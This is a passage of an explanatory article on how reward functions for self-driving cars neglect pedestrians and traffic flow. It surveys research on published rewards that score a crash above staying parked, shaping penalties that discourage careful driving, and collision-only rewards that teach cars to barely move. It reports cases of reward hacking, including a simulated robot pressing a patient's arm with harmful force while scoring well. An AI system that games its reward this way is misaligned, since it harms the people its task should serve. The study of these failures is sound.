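# Self-driving cars and reward design: how objectives such as avoiding collisions can neglect pedestrians and traffic flow

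## How a driving objective is written and what it can leave out

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Many times a second, its software takes in data from cameras and other sensors, predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go, and chooses a movement. To choose, it needs an *objective*, a statement of which movements are better. Engineers may write the objective as a score that training increases, a penalty that a planner minimizes, a threshold at which the car must brake, or a ranked list of rules.

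Nobody has yet written an objective that covers everything that matters about driving. Most objectives measure only part of it, typically collisions, speed and progress along the route, and a car can do well on these while endangering pedestrians or holding up traffic. In a simulator, researchers can read the objective, change one number and watch how the driving changes. On public roads, where robotaxis now carry passengers without a human driver, outsiders can see the driving but not the objective, which they have to infer from investigation reports and company statements.

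### Reward, return, policy and cost

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and described the basic loop. At each time step, the program receives a *state* (such as the car's speed and a camera image), selects an *action* (steer, accelerate, brake), and gets back the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network, and the *reward function* is the formula that calculates the reward.

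Adding up the rewards over a whole drive gives the *return*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where τ is the drive, s a state and a an action. The same policy meets different traffic on different days, so its overall score, J(π), is the return it earns on average. Training adjusts the policy to raise J. If one policy scores higher than another then, as far as the algorithm goes, it is the better driver.

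People who build planners tend to talk about *cost* rather than reward. A planner generates candidate paths, calculates a cost for each and picks the one with the lowest cost. Knox and colleagues treat cost as reward multiplied by −1, so designers can make the same mistakes in a cost function as in a reward function.

What goes into the formula? *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the driving terms that researchers have used into safety, progress, comfort and conformance to traffic rules. Current models usually combine their terms as a weighted linear sum, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), so a typical reward looks something like this:

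reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × jerk − w₄ × rule violations

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. Each weight in the objective works as an exchange rate. If a second saved earns 1 point and a collision loses 1,000, saving 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, makes up for one collision. Few people would accept that rate if it were explained to them this way, but it is easy to write into an objective.

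Much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, which is known only at the end. Learning from such a late signal is slow, so designers often add points for behaviour they think will help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called *reward shaping*, and it adds behaviour to the objective that nobody wants for its own sake.

### Who has a stake in a drive

An ordinary robotaxi trip across a city affects many people with different interests. The passenger wants a quick, comfortable ride. A pedestrian at a crossing wants to cross without being hit, frightened or kept waiting. A cyclist wants room. Drivers behind lose time whenever the car hesitates, an ambulance crew may need the lane it has stopped in, and residents are affected by what it does outside their homes at night. Knox and colleagues give a longer list that includes regulators, manufacturers, taxi businesses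 and society at large, and they add that the proper weight for each interest can change with the region and even the trip.

Among the usual terms in a driving objective, progress and comfort mainly benefit the passenger. Pedestrians appear mostly as something to avoid hitting. Drivers behind the car are left out unless a designer adds them, although the 2025 survey of motion planning includes effects on surrounding traffic among the things an objective might measure.

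An outcome with no term in the reward has no effect on the return. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work by Dario Amodei and others, describe such an omission as an implicit expression of indifference. Two drives with equal progress, comfort and collisions get the same return even if one of them kept an ambulance waiting for four minutes. If blocking the ambulance saves the robotaxi one second, blocking it even earns a higher return, because the reward includes the robotaxi's travel time but not the ambulance's delay.

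Omissions are often harmless, however, because the terms in the formula indirectly cover a good deal that it leaves out. A car that avoids collisions protects nearly everyone on the list, and a car rewarded for progress has some incentive to get moving when it is stuck, which clears the road for the traffic behind.

### Proxies, and three ways to get them wrong

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Proxies tend to become unreliable when a system is strongly optimized for them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to a 1975 work by Goodhart. For example, keeping to the middle of the lane is associated with driving well among ordinary drivers, but a car rewarded strongly enough for it will stay there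 when it should move over for a cyclist.

*Reward misspecification* is the gap between the reward as written and what the designer wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds and illustrates them with examples from traffic.

In *misweighting*, the reward includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights. One example is a reward that combines commuting time with acceleration, which is included because hard acceleration raises emissions. If acceleration gets too little weight, traffic pollutes more than intended. For a single car, the obvious example is a collision penalty set too low. Knox and colleagues found published reward functions that give a car a higher score for crashing than for staying parked.

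*Ontological* misspecification means choosing the wrong quantity to measure the intended idea. Congestion could mean long journeys or low average speed. The two sound interchangeable, but the choice matters once a program optimises one of them. In one of the paper's simulations, a merging car learned to block the ramp.

*Scope* misspecification means measuring the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets and still record an improvement. A robotaxi objective that includes only the car's own delay has the same defect on a smaller scale.

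A designer can correct a wrong weight in the objective by changing a number, but has to replace a wrong quantity with a different one. Widening an objective that is too narrow may require data that the car does not collect.

### A pedestrian, a bystander and eight cars

The weights in a reward can lead a car to put a pedestrian at risk to save a few seconds. In an invented example, a car approaches a crossing where a woman is waiting. Driving through ahead of her saves 6 seconds and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting her. The reward adds 1 point per second saved and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. The expected penalty is 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01 points, against 6 points gained, so the car drives through.

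The natural response is to raise the penalty. The break-even penalty is 600,000, which gives an expected penalty of 6 points. At 1,000,000, the expected penalty is 10 points, so the car yields.

The car would also stop for a man standing at the kerb waiting for a friend. He doesn't want to cross, but he might step out, so the software gives the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision as it did for the woman. The stop delays eight cars behind by 6 seconds each, 48 seconds in total, even though nobody crosses the road.

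Changing the collision weight cannot fix this. For any penalty w, the car compares w ÷ 100,000 with 6, and because the chance of a collision is the same for both people, the result is the same for both. The reward doesn't include whether a person wants to cross or has the right to. It also leaves out the queue, however long it is.

Suppose the designer adds only the queue to the reward. Stopping now carries a penalty of 54 points, 6 for the car itself and 48 for those behind, while driving on has an expected penalty of 10. The car drives past the bystander, as everyone would want, but it also drives past the woman at the crossing. Counting the queue has made her worse off because the reward still gives no value to letting her across.

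Software that better predicted that the man was less likely to step out would help in this instance. But a reward that counts only collisions would still reflect only a pedestrian's risk of being hit, and not her claim to use the road. A pedestrian who stands well back and waits for the car to stop is hard to hit, so her caution lowers the expected penalty for passing her, and the car has the least reason to stop for the most careful people.

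The crossing also fits the formal definition of *reward hacking* that Skalse and colleagues proposed. In everyday use the term means behaviour that raises the proxy while the real goal suffers. Their version takes two reward functions and calls the pair hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

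Let π be yielding to the woman and π′ be driving through. With the penalty at 1,000, the proxy scores π′ 5.99 points higher than π. Any true reward that properly values her crossing ranks π higher.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each at 1. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner values those two rooms more. Adding the bedroom to the request prevents any such reversal, even though the kitchen is still missing. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than any one thing kept. Traffic easily breaks that condition. The robotaxi saves 6 seconds, but each of the eight drivers in the queue loses 6, so the omitted delays total 48 seconds.

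Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions partly at random), any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable by their definition, which requires only that a bad switch between policies exists. They acknowledge that this is conservative, because training may never find the switch. By their count, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested, which is a more useful guide to how worried a designer should be. Knox and colleagues fairly object to the term "hacking", since it implies that the program is at fault, when the program has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

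### How current systems combine their objectives

Unlike the car at the crossing, which had one formula, current systems draw on several sources of guidance at once, so it can be hard to say where their objective is defined.

One approach, *imitation learning*, trains a network to reproduce recorded human driving and needs no explicit reward. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) regard it as a strong starting point for normal driving but fragile in rare or unfamiliar situations. They describe using reinforcement learning to refine the result, and filters to override unsafe actions while the car is driving. They also warn that combining safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into a single number biases the optimisation.

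NVIDIA's driving model shows the combination with its formula in plain view. As *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, the developers first train it to imitate human driving and to produce written reasons for each manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning follows. Part of the reward grades the reasons and checks that they match the movement. The part that scores the movement itself has three terms:

- the squared distance between the model's path and the human driver's;
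- a penalty if the path leads to a collision;
- a penalty for jerk.

None of them measures how long a pedestrian has waited or how many cars are queuing. Such considerations can still influence training through examples, because the scenarios include yielding to pedestrians and cases where the car has right of way or a pedestrian waves it through. How much these considerations count depends on what the recorded drivers did.

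Tesla relies heavily on this approach. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced its older code with a single network that runs from sensors to controls. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, quotes him on the "mini-trolley problems" of ordinary driving, such as whether to go through a puddle or swing briefly into an empty oncoming lane. He argues that a system trained on human data learns human values. Such a system at least learns human habits, but Xu and colleagues note that demonstrations can contain poor driving, and many motorists don't stop for people who are waiting to cross.

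Other developers rely more on a separate step that scores possible actions. The planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a policy trained only to stay on the road, avoid collisions and reach the goal. At each decision, the planner can simulate the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and score the results for comfort and lane position as well. The paper presents this as a way around the difficulty of writing a full driving reward, but it mostly moves that difficulty into the scoring function, where someone still has to decide what to include. Software from Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, also proposes many behaviours and then ranks them, as Aurora's *AI Alignment* explains. The company supplements the learned driving with fixed rules from the traffic code, but concedes that the code does not determine, for example, how quickly to slow down when another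 driver cuts in.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, uses most of these methods together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that predicts what others will do and generates paths, with reinforcement learning in simulation and a second model, the Critic, that judges the driving. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, defended that caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that relying on a single end-to-end model is risky because even the largest models hallucinate. The Critic looks for problems with safety, legality, smoothness and comfort, among other things,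 and Waymo also draws on feedback from riders and communities. Neither Waymo post gives the weight assigned to any of these factors.

Hand-written rules also take over when a car cannot safely continue its trip. The car must then reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by stopping. It may also contact *remote assistance*, staff who respond to its queries or suggest a path. These fallbacks are part of the objective too, because they determine what the car does when the ordinary scoring no longer applies.

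### Telling a bad objective from other faults

Because so little has been published, outsiders have to be careful about blaming a robotaxi's mistake on its objective. The record may show how fast the car was going, what its software had detected and what staff told it to do, but a claim about the objective is normally an inference from those facts. The mistake could also be due to a fault of perception or operations. In a *perception* fault, the software has a wrong picture of the scene, which includes wrongly predicting what someone will do. In an *operations* fault, the people or procedures around the car fail, such as when a safety driver is inattentive or a remote assistant gives a bad answer.

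The crossing shows how easily different causes can look alike. The car drives past the woman whenever the estimated chance of a collision, multiplied by the penalty, is less than 6. This happens with a penalty of 1,000 and an accurate estimate. It also happens with a penalty of 1,000,000 and an estimate ten times too low, because the expected penalty is then only 1 point. Or the car may have stopped correctly, asked for help and been told to proceed by someone who had misread the video. A bystander could not tell these cases apart without the logs, and even good logs may narrow the penalty only to a range, because any penalty under 600,000 sends the car through when the estimate is accurate.

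A practical test is whether the car would have behaved the same way if its software had represented the scene correctly and its staff had done their jobs. If so, the objective is the most likely cause. Often the causes will be mixed, because sensors and predictions sometimes fail in any system, and designers decide, on purpose or by omission, how a car behaves when its information about the road ahead is uncertain.

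## Published reward functions that prefer a crash to staying parked

Academic papers usually publish their reward functions, so anyone can check them by hand. Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI did this for research on reinforcement learning for driving. They gathered 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and arbitrarily picked ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, its time step, how much it discounted later rewards and which events ended a drive. For the other nine, the team had to write to the authors.

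The results show how specialists try to express good driving as a formula. Because they come from research projects, they aren't evidence of what any company uses to train its robotaxis.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function, most of them before training anything:

1. Does the reward contain *unsafe shaping*, meaning points for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same?
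2. Does it rank two drives in the same order as people would?
3. At what risk of a crash does driving score the same as not driving, and would people accept that risk?
4. Has the trained car found a *loophole*, a bad habit that raises its return? A well-known example is a program that circles endlessly to collect points for progress. To test for one, the designer scores a drive with the habit and the same drive without it.
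5. Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters, such as the passenger's comfort?
6. Does it count one outcome twice? A collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car.
7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error until the car drove well?
8. Does the paper omit part of the problem, such as the length of a time step?

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has something wrong with it. Checks 5 to 8 only give grounds for suspicion.

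### A crash halfway against a parked car

People are bad at giving drives consistent scores, but they can often tell at once which of two drives is better. The second check relies on this. If people consider drive A worse than drive B, then A should have the lower return:

$$\tau_A\prec\tau_B\iff G(\tau_A)<G(\tau_B)$$

A single pair of drives that breaks the rule exposes a flaw, which is serious if people feel strongly about the pair. Knox and colleagues chose a pair that almost anyone would rank without hesitation. In one drive, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked the whole time.

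Both returns could be estimated for nine of the ten reward functions. In the tenth paper's simulation, a collision appears to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of those seven comes from a racing video game and shouldn't be held to road-safety standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

The reward that the CARLA simulator's developers published in 2017 shows how this happens. At each step, it gives the car points for what has changed since the step before:

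- 1 for each metre travelled along the route
- 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained
- −0.00002 if collision damage goes from none to total
- −2 if the car moves entirely onto the sidewalk
- −2 if it moves entirely into the other lane

Smaller changes count in proportion, and a change in the opposite direction has the opposite sign.

Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car is wrecked in a crash halfway along it, at 60 km/h and entirely in the wrong lane. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for the lane and 0.00002 for the damage, which is as much as it earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

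Other rewards in the study produce similar gaps:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CARLA routes (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA routes with turn commands (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| A roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA routes with a separate motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

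Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but they expect other reasonable choices to give the same rankings. Most of these reward functions add points for distance or speed at every step but apply the crash penalty only once. The worst score for parking, −3,711, arises mainly because that reward function deducts points for the gap between the car's actual and desired speeds, which is largest when the car is parked.

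A trained car won't necessarily try to crash. In every row, finishing the route scores best, and a crash ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have collected on the rest of the route. In the CARLA reward, this loss is nearly all that discourages collisions, and it shrinks as the car nears its destination. A car that crashes in the last metre still scores about 1,000, only 3 points less than a perfect drive.

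The ranking matters most when the car should stay parked. Suppose thick fog makes one trip in ten too dangerous. Under the CARLA reward, a car that completes nine trips and refuses the tenth averages 903 points, while a car that also attempts the tenth and crashes halfway averages 953.

### How many successful drives make up for a crash

Two of the nine rewards do rank the parked car above the crash. To find out how cautious these two are, Knox and colleagues added a third drive, one that reaches its destination, and calculated the *indifference point*. This is the proportion p of successful drives at which setting out and staying put have the same expected return:

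$$G(\text{idle})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If the car succeeds more often than this, driving scores better than staying put. The designer can then compare p with the risk people accept in practice.

One of the two is a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection, sometimes with an obstructed view of the traffic. The car loses 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a crash, and it gains 1 point for reaching the far side. Assume that a successful crossing takes 5 seconds, that a crash happens halfway through a crossing, and that a car that never sets off waits for 20 seconds, when the simulation ends the attempt. Assume also that later points count as much as earlier ones. The returns are then:

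- success: 1 − 25 × 0.01 = 0.75
- crash: −10 − 12.5 × 0.01 = −10.125
- waiting: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{-1-(-10.125)}{0.75-(-10.125)}=\frac{9.125}{10.875}\approx0.839$$

or about 5.2 successes for each crash. A car that crashes on every seventh crossing would score better than one that stays where it is. In their appendix, Knox and colleagues assume a 4-second crossing and get p = 0.8349, or about 5.1 successes per crash, so the crossing time makes little difference.

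The length of the wait makes a large difference. The limit is 20 seconds when the car has a clear view and 60 seconds when something blocks it. Waiting out the longer limit loses 3 points instead of 1, so the same calculation gives only 1.9 successes per crash. When its view is blocked, a car can therefore crash more often and still score better than if it stayed parked.

To compare these figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distance:

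$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{route length}$$

The 0.5 is the half of the route the car covers before it crashes. For a crossing of about 20 metres, the intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 km per collision. The other reward that passed the preference check is from LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty rises with impact speed. This reward was the most cautious of the nine, breaking even at 1.02 km per collision, or roughly 25 successful 40-metre drives for each crash.

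Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates for American drivers to estimate how often a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes, multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, deploying a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher than not deploying it. The teenager's figure must therefore be about 2,000 km per collision. To hold the intersection car to the teenager's standard, its designers would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 175,000.

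The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, whereas a simulator may record every contact. The simulated car also spends its whole drive in an intersection, where collisions are more likely than on an open road. But even if each metre of intersection were a hundred times as dangerous as an average metre of road, the reward would still be too lenient by a factor of more than a hundred.

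### Penalties that keep a car from moving aside

Reward shaping causes a subtler problem. It speeds up learning by adding points for supposedly helpful behaviour to the true reward, which measures results, but these points can also change which policy scores highest. The designer may notice the faster learning but not that the highest-scoring policy now drives worse.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping can leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every situation a value, such as closeness to the destination, and bases the extra reward only on the change in that value. A car that drives in a circle ends up where it started, so it gains no extra reward.

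The same arithmetic weakens a penalty that the designer intended. In the CARLA reward, the sidewalk term counts only changes in how much the car overlaps the sidewalk, so a car loses 2 points when it mounts the sidewalk and gets them back when it leaves. If it hit nothing, it could drive 100 metres along the sidewalk, return to the road and finish with the same total reward as if it had never left. To discourage this, the designer would have to deduct points for every moment the car spends on the sidewalk.

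Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought another two arguably did. Of the eight among those 13 that they examined closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only three reported the return their cars achieved. Most evaluated the trained cars by other measures, which makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because it had learned what the reward encouraged.

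Much of the shaping discourages exactly what a careful driver does near people on foot. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving to a lane farther from pedestrians. Other penalties that they list have similar effects, as does the penalty for hard braking that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found in two papers:

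| The car loses points for | A careful driver might do this to |
|---|---|
| changing lanes | leave an empty lane beside someone walking along the road |
| leaving the centre of its lane | give a pedestrian at the kerb more room |
| overlapping the opposite lane | get around someone who has stepped off the kerb |
| delaying at a stop sign when it has right of way | let a slow walker finish crossing |
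| braking hard | stop for a child who runs out |
| having its turn signal on | warn people at a corner before turning |

The harm from such a penalty depends on its size relative to the collision penalty. Min and colleagues' 2019 reward for highway driving, one of the ten, deducts 0.25 points for a lane change and 10 for a collision. On those two terms alone, changing lanes is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 2.5 percentage points. A car maximizing them would therefore accept a 1 in 50 chance of a crash to avoid a lane change, a risk few passengers would accept.

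CIRL, the 2018 system that follows turn commands (see the table of returns), deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for each tenth of a second the car overlaps the opposite lane. Spending a second across the centre line, perhaps to avoid a pedestrian, therefore loses ten times as many points as hitting one. In both systems, a collision also forfeits the points the car could still have earned, so the total loss is greater than these figures suggest, but this extra loss shrinks towards the end of a route.

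Any objective involves trade-offs, and Knox and colleagues argue that it matters what the car is trading. If an objective includes both fuel and collisions, with sensible weights, doing slightly worse on one to do better on the other can improve the drive overall. Staying centred in the lane is usually good driving, but a car that gives up safety for it gets nothing of value in return. The developers of the racing-game reward saw a mild version of this problem when their cars took poor lines through bends because they always steered toward the middle of the track.

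### The case for a lenient crash penalty

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A car crashes constantly at the start of training, so a heavy penalty can stop it from learning to drive at all. Under the intersection reward, with a crash penalty of 10, a car that succeeds on half its attempts has an average return of −4.7. Waiting earns −1, so standing still is the better policy. At that success rate, driving beats waiting only if the penalty is below about 2.6. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that, in practice, a collision penalty with no reward for progress leads to policies that barely move.

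Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but reject a lenient penalty as the solution. The right penalty for training depends on how well the car currently drives, but the definition of good driving should not. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level people would accept on real roads, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it to the true value as the car improves. The leniency is then temporary and does not affect the final ranking of policies. Another option is to start training with a car that already drives reasonably well.

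The principle is sound, but Knox and colleagues did not test the method, and they list a demonstration as future work. At the intersection, the penalty would have to rise from about 2 to about 175,000, and nobody has shown that training stays stable over that range. Starting with a competent car looks more promising than it did in 2018, because many developers now begin with imitation learning.

### Tuning by trial and error

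Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained a car with it, looked at how the car drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Trial and error catches obvious failures. Knox and colleagues found no cars driving in endless circles, and they suspect that the designers had already noticed and removed such loopholes. But the method can reveal only faults that appear in the cars the designers train. No car in training has to choose between a certain crash and staying parked, so a designer could watch for weeks without discovering that the reward function ranks the crash higher. A reward function tuned this way may also work badly with a different learning algorithm or length of training. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching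 the car teaches the designers something new about what they want.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to solve a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The program can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

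Even with so little to get wrong, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. One participant gave these values:

- neither hungry nor thirsty: 1
- hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- thirsty but not hungry: −0.35
- both hungry and thirsty: −1

Over a whole run, the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points each time, even though each number looks reasonable for the moment it describes. Most participants (83%) reasoned by rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how the points would add up. The CARLA reward has the same weakness, because one point per metre seems modest at any single step but outweighs everything else in the formula over 500 metres.

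Almost all the participants (97%) also added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task without it.

Booth and colleagues found that the quality of a reward depended heavily on the training method. They ranked 5,196 grid-world rewards by how well programs trained on them performed, then changed a single training setting and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Of the 22 participants the team could assess, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet, because the abandoned reward had to do much better with only one algorithm, which might not be the one the participant had used.

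The team acknowledges that a grid world is very different from a road. But it has an agreed measure of success, which allowed them to prove that a reward was wrong. Similar mistakes would be harder to spot in driving, which has no such measure.

### Driving rewards since the survey

In 2024, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found much the same habits. Most papers just added their reward terms together, and those that used weights often set them by hand. None adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. Many used one flat penalty for all collisions, so a scrape at low speed counted the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The reviewers recommend penalties that depend on severity and on who or what the car hits, and they consider LeTS-Drive's speed-based formula a feasible way to measure severity. They found no method for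 validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which they think are impractical to do by hand for a task this complex.

Delavari and colleagues found in 2025 that more than 80% of the CARLA studies they reviewed used *model-free* algorithms, which learn from rewards without building a model of how traffic behaves. They list sparse rewards, which arrive too rarely to guide learning, among the field's persistent problems, and shaping is meant to solve this. They also name lane deviation as one of the most common measures for evaluating trained cars. A car that moves over for a pedestrian can therefore lose points in both training and evaluation.

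Recent papers still contain rewards of this kind. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a weighted average of terms for speed, lane-centring and steering, and replaces it with −10 after an accident. "Accident" covers collisions, leaving the road and stopping dangerously, so a dangerous stop loses as many points as a crash. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car gains points for distance and for speed up to 80 km/h, and loses them for straying from the lane centre, leaving the road or crashing. Crashing halfway would score better than staying parked if the car had already collected more points than the crash penalty takes away, as was the case with the 2017 reward.

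*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites the faults that Knox and colleagues found in the risk tolerance and preference order of published reward functions. It argues that most driving rewards still combine several aims into one number and so lose their relative priority. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least give the weights a common unit.

Two recent papers have turned the preference check into a practical tool. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function's ranking of whole runs agrees with an expert's. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Ten chose dense rewards, which give feedback throughout the run, over sparse ones.

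Other researchers use language models to do the trial and error of designing rewards. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents that process images and text write shaped driving rewards, and the system judges each reward by how often the trained car completes its task. Harm that does not stop the car from completing the task has no effect on that score.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used simulated robots, not cars, to test six published methods in which a language model writes a reward, examines the trained policy and revises the reward. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, much as the eight driving teams had done by hand. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two raters, both authors on the paper, judged all nine unnatural. A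 robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

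## Cars that learn to stand still or wait at green lights

Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined penalized crashes too lightly, but a reward can also make a car too cautious. If the reward deducts points for crashes and gives none for making progress, the car scores best by not moving. Such a reward doesn't penalize stopping, even though a stopped car may block everyone behind it.

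### When only crashes count

The simplest safety reward deducts 1 point for a collision and gives 0 at every other step. Two recent papers used it as a baseline, called TIRL-SAC, when testing their own rewards in the same small town in the CARLA simulator. The formula comes from Cao and colleagues (2022), and the training algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC).

In *DriveMind*, the car averaged 0.37 km/h in testing, far below walking pace. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) added pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to the traffic. Its version averaged 0.45 km/h and covered about 1.5 metres per attempt, and neither car ever reached a destination.

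Both papers also trained cars on a reward from Chen and colleagues, labelled Chen-SAC, which combines a collision penalty with incentives for speed, lane-centring and smooth steering. These cars drove at more than 20 km/h, and many of their trips failed:

| Test | Reward | Average speed | Route completion | Destination reached | Collisions per attempt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *DriveMind* | TIRL-SAC | 0.37 km/h | 0.01 | 0% | not reported |
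| *DriveMind* | Chen-SAC | 21.4 km/h | 0.29 | 8% | not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | TIRL-SAC | 0.45 km/h | 0.01 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Huang and colleagues | Chen-SAC | 24.3 km/h | 0.49 | 50% | 0.50 |

The papers define route completion differently, so that column is comparable only within each paper.

The collision-only result follows from the formula. If a drive has a chance q of ending in a crash, its expected return is −q. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and a parked car gets it as long as nobody runs into it. A flawless drive across town also gets 0. With these values, the equation for the indifference point becomes

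$$0=p\times 0+(1-p)\times(-1)$$

so p = 1. Driving only ties with parking if the car never crashes, and otherwise it loses. Changing the penalty to 1,000,000 or 0.01 makes no difference, because the reward has no other term to weigh against it. Parking is also much easier to learn, because a beginner that brakes gets the maximum score immediately.

The percentage of drives with a crash doesn't show whether a car is standing still or waiting at green lights. At the end of training, Huang and colleagues' TIRL-SAC car crashed in 8.3% of its drives, compared with 29.3% for the Chen-SAC car, but it covered only 14 metres per drive, compared with 561. The TIRL-SAC car had 131 collisions per kilometre, and the Chen-SAC car had 2.7.

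TIRL-SAC averaged 15.2 km/h in training, which doesn't fit a parked car. At that speed, 14 metres takes about three seconds. Huang and colleagues attribute the short distance to the car suppressing its own movement, but some drives may have ended early because the car swerved out of its lane. The simulator stops a drive when the car strays more than 3 metres from the lane centre, and the reward deducts nothing for that, so leaving the road without hitting anything scores the same as parking or driving perfectly.

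Cars trained with more elaborate rewards can also learn to barely move. LORD uses a model that compares images with text, and deducts points when the scene resembles a description of danger. In *DriveMind*'s tests, a car trained with LORD averaged 0.17 km/h. A variant called LORD-Speed averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 67% of its trips without a collision, although its average collision speed rose from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h. In Huang and colleagues' tests of 12 methods, only VLM-RM, another reward based on text descriptions, had no collisions, but its car averaged 0.08 km/h and never reached its destination.

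### Paying for progress without punishing patience

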